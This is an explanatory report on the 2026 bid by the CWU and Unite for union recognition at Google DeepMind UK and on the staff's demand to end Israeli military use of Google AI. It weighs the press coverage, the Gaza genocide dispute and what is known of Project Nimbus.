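# Israeli military use of Google AI as an issue in the Google DeepMind UK union campaign

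## What is the union campaign at Google DeepMind, and who is involved?

On 5 May 2026 two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of UK staff at Google DeepMind, the company's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. In a statement carried in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), the CWU said the staff behind the request were seeking an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. They also wanted Google to restore a pledge, dropped in February 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Their other demands were an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

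The request came a week after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks. If successful, it would create the first union at a frontier AI lab, one of the handful of organisations that build the most advanced general models, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). On 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the public body that mediates between British employers and unions. The unions have since applied for recognition through the legal route. As of 1 December 2026, a ballot of about 1,200 London staff had yet to take place, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

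DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU voted on whether to ask for recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour. The union published the percentage but not the number of votes, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion across the laboratory. Several headlines in May overstated the result by announcing that DeepMind workers had "voted to unionise". A company spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize", which is correct if the phrase means a ballot of the whole staff.

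### Who builds Gemini and who sells it

DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, still runs it. The laboratory is based in London and has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Its best-known product is Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that work with text, images, sound, video and code.

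Google Cloud, a separate part of the company from DeepMind, handles most sales of Gemini to governments. It rents computing power, storage and AI tools to outside customers, and has its own management and sales staff. DeepMind trains and tests the models, and Google then runs them in its data centres for its own products, such as the Gemini app, and for Google Cloud's paying customers. A ministry or army with a suitable cloud contract can send a model documents, pictures or recordings and receive summaries, translations or descriptions, within any limits set by the contract and Google's terms of use. Israeli public bodies buy from Google Cloud under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 that Google shares with Amazon.

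A researcher who improves Gemini's ability to interpret video does not choose its customers, but every customer using that version gets the improvement. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), an anonymous DeepMind software developer contrasted the company's talk of benefiting humanity, and colleagues' work on weather forecasting, with the possibility that Israel could use the same models to analyse drone footage from Gaza. The developer was describing what the models can do, and did not cite a specific case of the Israeli military using them this way.

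The same arrangement explains why organisers discuss Gemini as a way to apply pressure. Staff in London cannot cancel a cloud contract, but they can stop improving Gemini, which Google Cloud sells. Organisers call this a "research strike", in which staff would withhold work they expect to improve core products significantly. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff in several countries were considering such strikes along with in-person protests, so the campaign extends beyond the request for union recognition in the UK.

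Google DeepMind and Google Cloud both belong to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so an executive above the two could in principle settle the matter for both. But the managers who deal with DeepMind's staff day to day do not negotiate with the Israeli government.

### The unions and the people named in the dispute

The CWU has traditionally represented postal and telecommunications workers. DeepMind employees join its branch for technology staff, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), which dates from 2020. Unite is one of the largest unions in Britain, with members in manufacturing, transport and many other industries. The two unions want joint recognition, so both would negotiate with Google.

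The two unions had worked together at Google before. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes a joint committee that sought recognition for Google's UK workforce in general, citing the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. By November 2025 the unions had taken a case over Google UK Limited to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides disputed recognition claims (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). As of May 2026, neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union, the DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan. The DeepMind request is narrower than the earlier campaign, covering roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people in a British workforce of about 7,000.

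John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote the letter of 5 May to Debbie Weinstein, whom The National called the head of Google UK. Chadfield has been the campaign's most visible spokesperson. The DeepMind employees who have talked to reporters have mostly done so anonymously.

That title appears to be out of date. In December 2024 Google put Weinstein in charge of its business across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Kate Alessi was due to take over as UK managing director in June 2025, according to TechMarketView's *Google appoints Alessi as new UK MD* (2025). Google's profile page, *Debbie Weinstein*, adds to the confusion by describing Weinstein as president for the whole region under a heading that still has the old UK title.

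A third union, Prospect, is also recruiting at Google but is not a party to the DeepMind request. On 2 November 2026, it announced an agreement that lets it meet staff in Google's UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*). Prospect hopes to sign up enough members to seek its own recognition, focusing on pay, flexible working and Google's internal use of AI.

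### Joining a union and having one recognised

Anyone who works at Google in Britain can join a union without anyone's permission. Members can get advice and legal help, and bring a union official to a disciplinary or grievance hearing. But Google does not have to negotiate with a union just because some of its staff have joined.

Recognition creates that duty. Once an employer recognises a union, the union bargains for a defined group of staff, the bargaining unit, and the results cover everyone in the group, including people who never joined. An employer can grant recognition voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can ask the CAC to impose recognition under the process described in the government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*. The CAC looks at whether the union has enough support in the group, and it can order a ballot.

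A union that applies for recognition may not get it. In May 2025, the CWU asked for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, covering all permanent staff except managers. A year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it. Prospect's agreement gives it the right to recruit Google's employees and talk to them, but this is not recognition and does not require Google to bargain with the union.

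Recognition usually concerns ordinary terms of employment. The two unions circulated a petition among Google's British staff, Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which asked for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". When Google refused the DeepMind request, a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain collectively "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Muvija M (2026) in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*. Neither list includes military contracts, so a staff vote for recognition would not be a vote to end sales to Israel, and winning it would not by itself oblige Google to discuss those sales.

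One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that unionising could restore influence that employees had lost since 2018, when protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The researcher imagined staff having a say in ethics reviews or decisions about deploying AI, or even a seat on Alphabet's board, but conceded that employees' influence had never been "very direct" and had worked by making controversial projects too damaging to Google to continue.

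### The war in Gaza and the dispute over the word "genocide"

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. By Israel's count the attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. Israel responded with an air and ground war in Gaza, in which its military says it has lost more than 400 soldiers. The death toll reported by Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, passed 70,000 in late November 2025. A ceasefire brokered by the United States took effect on 10 October 2025 and greatly reduced the fighting, but people have continued to die. In August 2026 South Africa's foreign ministry was still referring to a "so-called ceasefire" and accusing Israel of killing Palestinian children, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to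 comply with ICJ orders*. Israel has described its strikes during the truce as responses to violations by Hamas.

Whether Israel's conduct amounts to genocide is both a legal and a political question. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts, including killing members of a group and imposing living conditions meant to destroy it. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Most of the argument is about intent, because even a very large number of deaths does not prove intent.

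In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts that can constitute genocide, and that statements by Israeli leaders and the military's conduct showed the necessary intent. The commission's members are independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and their conclusions do not bind any state. Amnesty International had already concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem did so in July 2025. The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution saying the same in August 2025.

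Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. Its foreign ministry called the commission's report "distorted and false" and demanded that the UN abolish the commission. Israel says that it is fighting Hamas in self-defence, that it warns civilians before attacks, and that Hamas is responsible for the civilian toll because it operates among civilians. Some governments have not called Israel's actions genocide, but have not accepted all of Israel's arguments either. The British government said in September 2025 that it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent.

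The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has yet to decide whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. South Africa brought the case against Israel in December 2023. In January 2024 the court found it plausible that the rights South Africa invoked needed protection, and issued an interim order requiring Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts and to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza. South Africa says Israel has disobeyed the court's orders, and filed a dossier on the subject in August 2026.

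A judgment is years away, as South Africa has until November 2027 to answer Israel's written arguments and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). According to Maariv's *פסיקה דרמטית בהאג* ("Dramatic ruling in The Hague"), the court took a broader approach to proving intent when it found, in a separate case, that Myanmar had committed genocide, and experts think this could help South Africa.

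Nicaragua has also brought a case to the court accusing Germany of "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel. Germany asked the judges in September 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). The case concerns a state's obligations, so it would not decide whether a company such as Google had acted unlawfully.

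Some DeepMind staff make a similar charge against their employer. An unnamed employee told Computer Weekly that Google's models "already are aiding Israel's genocide of Palestinians". The employee said DeepMind's leadership has repeatedly told staff that the work serves only administrative purposes. Google has said publicly that Project Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. The employee argued that even administrative help would make genocide cheaper and faster. That argument depends on both the claim that Israel is committing genocide and the claim that Google's AI materially helps the institutions responsible.

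### Main dates

- **2021:** Google and Amazon win the Project Nimbus contract.
- **7 October 2023:** Hamas leads the attack on southern Israel, and the war in Gaza begins.
- **29 December 2023:** South Africa brings its genocide case against Israel at the ICJ.
- **February 2025:** Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- **16 September 2025:** The UN commission of inquiry concludes that Israel has committed genocide, which Israel denies.
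- **10 October 2025:** The ceasefire in Gaza takes effect.
- **5 May 2026:** The CWU and Unite ask Google to recognise them for DeepMind's UK staff.
- **19 May 2026:** Google declines voluntary recognition and offers talks through Acas.

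## What did the May 2026 letter and the reports of it say about Israel?

John Chadfield of the CWU wrote to Debbie Weinstein at Google to ask for union recognition. The sentences that reporters quoted from the letter do not mention Israel. The demand that Israel stop using Google's AI came from a press statement the CWU issued the same day and from DeepMind employees who spoke anonymously. Most news reports of 5 May 2026 did not clearly separate the letter, the statement and the employees' comments. Readers could easily have concluded that staff had written to management to demand an end to sales to Israel, but the published evidence does not show that they did.

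### The letter to Google

Computer Weekly quoted two sentences from the letter, in which Chadfield hoped "that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary" and looked forward to working with Google "in a spirit of co-operation". Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* reported that the unions also warned they would go to the Central Arbitration Committee if Google refused.

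The CWU shared the letter with the press. Alliance News, Gizmodo and Computer Weekly all described parts of it, and none reported a demand about Israel in it. This is fairly weak evidence about the full text, since journalists might leave a sentence out of a short news story.

Leaving Israel out would be normal for such a letter, however. Under British law, a formal request for recognition must be in writing, identify the unions and the group of staff they want to represent, and state that it is made under the statutory procedure. The unions do not have to explain why staff want a union, and a list of political demands would not strengthen the request legally. The omission is therefore weak evidence of how much the organisers cared about Israel.

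Chadfield gave Google 10 working days to recognise the unions or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated negotiations. Some reports, including The National's, shortened this to "10 days", which would have put the deadline on 15 May. Counted in working days from the day after the letter, the deadline was 19 May. Google replied that day, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Because Google refused recognition but offered to negotiate, the two sides had another 20 working days for talks, which they could extend by agreement, as Muvija M explained.

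### The CWU's statement and its four demands

Alliance News carried a union statement that DeepMind workers were "seeking an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military". Computer Weekly printed the same sentence without crediting the union, and Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* changed only a few words. The outlets almost certainly worked from the same press material, so their agreement does not independently confirm what staff wanted. The union clearly made the demand, but it is much less clear how many DeepMind employees share it.

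The wording is also ambiguous about what Google would have to stop. The CWU referred to "the US military" but only to "Israel", which, taken literally, includes civilian ministries as well as the army. Nolan understood the statement to mean the Israeli military, and The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Project Nimbus supplies Israeli public bodies in general, so Google could meet the narrower demand by excluding the military, if the contract allows that, but would have to give up the whole contract to meet the wider one.

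The statement's other three demands were to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. None of these would obviously end Israeli military use of Google's AI. The CWU summarised the old pledge as a "commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools", which is broader than what Google had promised. Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons, other technologies mainly intended to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. They did not rule out military customers or every kind of surveillance. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, while the pledge was in force, so restoring it would not by itself end the contract. Staff could argue that particular Israeli uses broke the pledge, but they would need to know what those uses were.

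An ethics body might help them find out, but its value would depend on whether it could see and block customer contracts. The reports of 5 May gave no details of its powers or membership. If it could only advise, the decision about Israel would stay with the executives who make it now.

The right to refuse work would protect an employee's conscience, but Google could assign the work to someone else. The right is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, as a DeepMind employee argued in *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an unsigned ZNetwork opinion article that supports the union drive. The employee wrote that modern models can "generalise beyond the context for which they were trained", so engineers may build something useful in war without intending to. Someone improving Gemini's handling of video may never see a project labelled "Israel" that they could refuse. The employee concluded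 that staff need collective, political protection. This is an argument for a union, but it also suggests that the individual right would achieve little on its own.

Organisers had aims besides these four. Gizmodo reported that the CWU's technology branch posted a list that also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers. Gizmodo's account of the list does not mention Israel. According to the ZNetwork article, the branch wanted to negotiate over recent military contracts and how Google uses its employees' work, and to get assurances about redundancies caused by automation. When the CWU described the campaign again on 20 May, it mentioned the abandoned pledge, the right of refusal and the ethics body, but not Israel or the US military.

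The union's named officials were less explicit about Israel than its statement was. Newspapers quoted Chadfield as saying that staff were connecting with "some of the most oppressed people in communities around the world", and that they were well placed to demand that Google stop "circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts". Neither remark names Israel or Gaza. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* said, in its own words, that the first remark referred to workers who wanted to stop Israel using Google's technology in "its genocide in Gaza". Dave Ward, the CWU's general secretary, told Truthout that AI developed without accountability for its direction or purpose was bad for society as a whole. His quoted remarks don't mention Israel either.

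### The 98% vote and Google's first reply

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) later specified that the DeepMind members who voted 98% in favour belonged to its technology branch, UTAW, and were voting on whether to seek voluntary recognition. The figure therefore measures support for asking Google to recognise the unions and doesn't directly measure views on Israel. A member could have voted yes because of the Pentagon deal, job security or the dropped pledge. The union published no separate figure for how many members wanted to end Israeli use of Google's AI.

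The union gave no turnout, but the percentage implies a minimum. If the CWU rounded to the nearest whole number, at least 40 people must have voted, because a single vote against in any smaller group would have brought the result below 97.5%. Forty people would be about 4% of the 1,000 staff the unions hoped to represent, though the true number could be far higher.

Published accounts do not establish how many workers took part. Carroll (2026) wrote in *Google AI workers demand union recognition over use of technology*, a Sky News report, that "scores" of workers were demanding recognition. The New Arab wrote that scores of employees had sent the letter, though Chadfield wrote it on their behalf. Middle East Eye said "hundreds" had voted to unionise, but the only result it gave was the same 98% of CWU members. The employee writing for ZNetwork referred to a "significant number" of union members.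 Hundreds of votes would be impressive in a workforce of this size, but the published information does not confirm that many.

According to Gizmodo's summary of The Guardian's reporting, the vote took place in April, when Google was reportedly preparing to sign its agreement with the Pentagon. Muvija M described the vote as "employee-organised".

Google first replied on procedure, saying that there had been no vote to unionise. This did not contradict the CWU, which had claimed only that its own members had voted. The DeepMind spokesperson also told Nolan that the request was a standard process in its very early stages, and that Google had always valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

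The spokesperson did not respond to the four demands or mention Israel. Gizmodo, which had received no immediate reply from Google, printed an earlier Google statement about the Pentagon agreement. In that statement, Google said that it was proud to support national security and that it helped government agencies with tasks such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation. It also said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The statement defended work for the United States and was not an answer to the complaint about Israel.

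### What Computer Weekly reported

Computer Weekly, a British technology publication, mentioned the Israeli military in its headline, and the summary below it said staff were concerned about Google's involvement in "hi-tech systems used in Gaza and Iran wars". The article gives limited support for this. On Iran, it cites Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2019, and says the US has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the war. On Gaza, it cites Project Nimbus.

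The article describes Nimbus as a joint Google and Amazon scheme to supply Israel with cloud services and AI during the Gaza campaign, in which it says more than 70,000 people died. The companies won the contract two years before the fighting began, so this description could wrongly suggest that they set up the programme for the war. The article accurately reports that Google employees have protested against Nimbus. It does not identify a Google system that Israeli forces used in Gaza, or cite a document showing such use.

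The most serious accusation came from the unnamed employee, who said that Google's models already help Israel commit genocide and that even the administrative use DeepMind's leaders describe makes it "cheaper, faster and more efficient". The employee wanted this to "end immediately", along with harm to Iranians and to "human lives anywhere". Computer Weekly did not accompany the quotation with Israel's denial that it is committing genocide or Google's position that Nimbus is not aimed at military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

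The same quotation appeared almost word for word in Middle East Eye, The New Arab, Carroll's report and the Morning Star's *Google DeepMind workers launch union recognition bid*. The most likely explanation is that the CWU sent it to journalists with its statement. Its appearance in five outlets does not mean that five employees made the accusation or five reporters checked it. None of the five reports gives the employee's job or explains how the employee would know what Israel does with the models. The quotation is therefore only weak evidence of what the Israeli military has done with Google's AI, though it is good evidence of how at least one employee saw the company's work.

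The claim about administrative use does not depend on Google's models selecting targets or analysing intelligence. An army has to manage supplies, schedules, translation and large amounts of paperwork. Software that does this more cheaply frees people and money for other things, including fighting. Someone who believes Israel is committing genocide could reasonably object to providing that help.

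Many ordinary suppliers make an army or a government more efficient, including those that sell it electricity, vehicles and office software. Whether Google's contribution is worse than theirs depends on how much difference its AI makes, whether Israel could easily replace it, and which institutions use it. The employee's quotation doesn't address any of these. It also leaves unclear whether DeepMind's leaders meant administrative work for the Israeli military or for the Israeli government in general. It would be an important admission if they meant the military, but close to what Google has said publicly about Nimbus if they meant the government in general.

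Computer Weekly had some material of its own, in particular the two quotations from Chadfield's letter. It also stated as fact that DeepMind staff around the world were considering protests and research strikes. Nolan attributed similar information to the CWU, so this claim too probably came from the union.

### What The National reported

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed comments that a DeepMind software developer made to it directly. These comments do not appear in the other reports, so they supplement the quotation that the CWU seems to have circulated. Both speakers are anonymous, so they could be the same person.

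The developer's comments about events inside DeepMind are the most credible, because an employee could have seen those events first-hand. The developer said that staff had organised "a couple of petitions", each signed by hundreds of employees, and that management had ignored them. Staff had also raised the subject at town halls, the company's all-staff meetings, and managers had responded with "non-answers" prepared by communications staff, according to the developer. The National did not print a reply from Google to these complaints.

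The petitions may not have been about Israel. The developer was speaking about military use of AI in general and did not say what either petition asked for. The ZNetwork article describes a petition that several hundred employees signed against the decision to drop the weapons and surveillance pledge, and also says Google ignored the petition. If this was one of the two, its aim was broader than ending the work for Israel.

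The employee quoted in Computer Weekly said DeepMind's leaders had repeatedly assured staff that the work served only administrative purposes. If this account and the complaint about non-answers are both right, management did give staff an answer, but at least some employees found it evasive or did not believe it.

The developer was more cautious about Gaza than the other employees, and spoke only of what the models could do with drone footage. The employee in Computer Weekly said the models "already are" helping Israel. The ZNetwork article went further, saying that DeepMind workers had suspected Israel was using their AI "directly in the Gaza genocide", and that a Google Cloud whistleblower had confirmed this by revealing that the Israeli military used Gemini to analyse drone footage. "Confirmed" is too strong if the only support is one whistleblower's account. These differences are easy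 to miss when news reports present DeepMind staff as having a single view.

The developer told The National that a union would let staff raise their concerns formally in negotiations. If Google ignored them there too, direct action would be possible. "We would discuss doing a research strike," the developer said, or stopping work on improvements to Gemini. None of the reports said a strike had begun. British law also limits when employees can strike without risking legal consequences.

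WIRED reported that a recognised union would probably demand that Google withdraw from its contract with Israel. This prediction connects the request for recognition to Nimbus more directly than the published parts of Chadfield's letter do. According to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), an employee told WIRED that a union would allow staff to demand a say in how Google's products are used. Semafor questioned how far this could go, because British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. It said the union could still cause Google bad publicity and might give the company a reason to slow its investment in Britain.

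## What does Google sell to the Israeli government and military?

Google sells Israeli public bodies services ranging from email and data storage to AI tools under Project Nimbus. The Ministry of Defense is a customer, and Google expected it to be the largest. Neither Google nor Israel has published the final contract, so most of the details come from leaked documents, some of which conflict.

### How Project Nimbus works

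Israel's Ministry of Finance leads Project Nimbus, which began in 2019 to move government computing from ministries' own machines to commercial clouds. The *Nimbus Tender*, from Israel's Government Procurement Administration, publicly lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli military among the bodies working with the finance ministry on the project.

In April 2021 Google and Amazon beat Microsoft and Oracle to Israel's Nimbus cloud contract. They were to build data centres in Israel at an estimated cost of 4 billion shekels, about $1.2 billion at the time, according to Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* (2021). The price usually given for the contract probably comes from this estimate of building costs, and it covers both companies, so it is a poor guide to Google's income from Israel.

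Google internally forecast its own revenue from the deal at $1.26 billion over seven years, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, published in December 2024. It expected $525 million of this to come from the Ministry of Defense and $208 million from the rest of the central government. Other expected customers included local governments and health care providers. The forecasts date from around the time of the deal, and Google has not disclosed what the ministry actually spent.

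Google opened its Tel Aviv "region", a cluster of data centres, more than a year after winning the contract, The Media Line reported in *Google Cloud Launches Israel Region*. Google Cloud said in its 2021 announcement that private companies can use it too. But the location matters to the government because data stored there stays in Israel and under Israeli law.

A ministry that wants to move a system to the cloud follows rules set by the government's digital agency. It can hire an approved contractor to do the move, then rent services from Google or Amazon. It monitors the cost under the finance ministry's central policy. It can also buy other companies' software through an online marketplace on either cloud. Google's marketplace for Nimbus customers included Foundry, a data analysis program from the American defence contractor Palantir, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms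 Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024).

Much of the work is ordinary administration. Globes' *Fears Nimbus project may lack funding*, from December 2025, reports that the project has helped the tax authority check invoices and helped officials work out who qualifies for welfare. The government also used it to set up a system within 14 days for people evacuated during the war. In an October 2023 document for ministries, Google Cloud (2023) advertised backups and security monitoring under Nimbus to help them withstand cyberattacks and emergencies.

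An appendix to the Israeli procurement rules has a long list of bodies that must buy any cloud services they want from Google or Amazon, unless two government committees grant an exemption. The Intercept found that the list includes the Bank of Israel, the airports authority, and two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. It also includes the Settlement Division, which helps to expand Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank.

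### The length of the contract and its status in late 2026

The contract runs from May 2021 to May 2028, and Israel can extend it by 11 years, for a total of 18, according to Who Profits, an Israeli research group that opposes corporate involvement in the occupation. A leaked Google report instead gives a maximum of 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away", according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). No public source explains the difference. Under either figure, Israel can keep Google in the contract for much longer than the seven years that news reports usually mention.

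As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Israel had extended or cancelled the contract. The first term had about 17 months left. Globes reported that in late 2025 officials feared defence would take priority over the project in the 2026 budget. But according to Who Profits, the government announced in January 2026 that all ministries would get Google Workspace, the company's package of email, documents and video calls, as part of Nimbus.

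Google was still seeking business from the Israeli government in autumn 2026. On 19 October, Google Cloud's Israeli branch held a conference in Jerusalem, where its director for public-sector customers spoke about AI agents (Hatoni, 2026, *בעידן החדש, מנועי ה-AI עובדים עבורנו*, "In the new era, AI engines work for us"). Nati Cohen, head of the government's digital agency, told the conference that about 25,000 government employees already used AI at work. He wanted all government employees to use it by the end of 2027 (Hatoni, 2026, *עד סוף 2027, כל עובדי הממשלה יהיו משתמשי AI*, "By the end of 2027, all government employees will be AI users").

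The defence side of the contract is harder to check. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, October 2026) described Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms makers. Biddle linked to The Intercept's earlier reports for this, so the description adds no new evidence about what the military was buying in 2026.

### The AI tools on offer

Much of what outsiders know about the tools comes from The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), which drew on Google's training materials for Nimbus users. They show that Israeli customers could use the full set of AI tools on Google Cloud at the time, including:

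- **Cloud Vision**, which labels the contents of pictures using a model that Google has already trained. It can detect that a picture contains a face. Google did not let it do facial recognition, which means working out whose face it is.
- **Object tracking**, which follows something, such as a car, through a video.
- **Sentiment analysis**, which guesses at the emotions in writing, speech or facial expressions.
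- **AutoML**, which lets customers train a model on their own data without building one from scratch. A customer might supply thousands of labelled photographs, and Google's computers would produce a model that applies the same labels to new ones.

AutoML is the hardest of these for Google to control, because the customer chooses the data and the purpose. Customers can also download the finished model and run it on their own devices. Liz O'Sullivan, who runs an AI auditing company, told The Intercept that customers could turn a body camera or phone into a surveillance machine this way without Google knowing.

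Some of the tools did not work well. In a demonstration, Google's software rated the giant grinning face at the entrance to Sydney's Luna Park "very unlikely" to show any of the emotions it tested for. It also rated the amusement park more likely to be a Hindu temple than an amusement park. When someone at a training session asked whether Nimbus could help detect lies, a Google engineer said it could in principle. Researchers told The Intercept that this kind of lie detection has no sound scientific basis.

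The training materials show what Israeli agencies could use, but not what they used. Most were standard Google Cloud lessons that the company had given to other customers. But they also mentioned courses for particular agencies, such as the Ministry of Defense, which suggests Google expected people there to use the service.

Gemini did not exist in 2022, so the materials do not cover it. Google now sells access to it through Vertex, a platform where customers can run Google's models or build their own AI applications. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Google employees worked to give Israel's defence establishment access to Vertex, according to Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza*, which summarised documents obtained by The Washington Post. One request was for an AI assistant that could process documents and audio recordings. Access to Vertex would not by itself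 prove that the military used Gemini.

Israel probably has the right to buy Gemini through Nimbus. In an analysis of the deal, Israel's finance ministry wrote that the government could "make use of any service", according to a +972 Magazine article that The Wire republished. If that is accurate, Google would not have needed to renegotiate the contract when it added Gemini to its cloud. Much less information is public about which Israeli agencies have adopted Gemini. Cohen's 25,000 AI users, for instance, do not necessarily use it.

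### The evidence that the military is a customer

Israel said from the beginning that Nimbus was partly for defence. Reuters (2021) reported that the finance ministry described it as a cloud service for the government, the "defence system" and other groups. The military was therefore allowed to buy services through Nimbus, but this does not show that it was buying from Google, because Amazon could have supplied everything it wanted.

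TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, from April 2024, gave much stronger evidence about Google, based on a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, nearly six months into the war. The draft shows that the Ministry of Defense already had a "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point through which it could store data and use AI services. The ministry wanted Google's consultants to help it give "multiple units" access. Google would charge more than $1 million for a year of work, after a 15% Nimbus discount on its consulting fees.

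Neither side had signed the copy that TIME saw. A Google employee had asked for a version to sign, commenting that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". The consultancy may therefore have gone ahead, but the draft does not prove it. The draft is stronger evidence for the landing zone, which it treats as something the ministry had already set up. TIME found no evidence that Israel used Google Cloud to choose targets, and the contract does not specify any military application.

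The evidence that Google supplies Israel's arms makers is weaker. The Intercept could not tell from the procurement rules what Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael had bought, or whether Google or Amazon had sold it to them. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. In its 2025 report, The Intercept described Israel Aerospace Industries as a Google customer under Nimbus, but gave no details of the services. Even if both companies were Google customers, the charge that Google helps to make weapons would depend heavily on whether they used the cloud for payroll or for designing missiles.

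### Google's "not directed at" statement

Google's standard reply is that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" that are "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The company gave this version to The Intercept for its report of 1 May 2024. A workload is a program or task that a customer runs in the cloud.

Google had used a slightly different version before. In a TIME story published on 8 April 2024, a spokesperson said that Google's work was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", and that Nimbus was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". The statement is probably older, since KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, quoted the same words after a protest at Google's offices there, most likely the one on 14 December 2023.

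Some press articles get the dates wrong. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, places Google's statement to TIME in 2026, which could suggest that Google gave a new assurance about the Nimbus contract after the Pentagon deal. Wullman (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* ("Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest"), quotes Google's position but dates the contract to 2024, which could suggest that Google signed it during the war.

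Google does not deny in the statement that the military is a customer. It describes what the contract is "directed at", which is a claim about the contract's purpose, not a promise to block other uses. The wording also leaves room for military work unrelated to weapons or intelligence. As a government ministry, the Ministry of Defense fits Google's description of its customers, although the state-owned arms makers do not.

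The Intercept reported that, according to Google's internal reports, Nimbus would cover unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, while a separate contract code-named "Natrolite" would cover classified work. Google did not answer when asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. If the work was divided this way in practice, Google could truthfully say that Nimbus was not aimed at classified work. But the list of ministries it gave TIME was misleading, because it left out the one that Google had expected to spend the most.

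### What Google agreed to

Cloud companies normally keep the right to suspend customers who break their rules, but Israel wanted to make sure that Google and Amazon could not suspend it. Officials worried that a foreign court might order the companies to cut off service, or that employees and shareholders might press them to, according to the +972 article in The Wire. The article was part of an investigation published in October 2025 by +972, the Hebrew news site Local Call and The Guardian, based on leaked finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract.

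The investigation found that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even where that use breaks the companies' own terms. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology. The companies also can't refuse to serve a particular agency. In 2021, reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end its service to the government. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," the lawyer replied, The Intercept reported.

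Microsoft, which supplies Israel under separate contracts, had more freedom to restrict its services. In September 2025 it cut off the Israeli military's access to some of its products after journalists revealed that Israel had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, in breach of the company's terms. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

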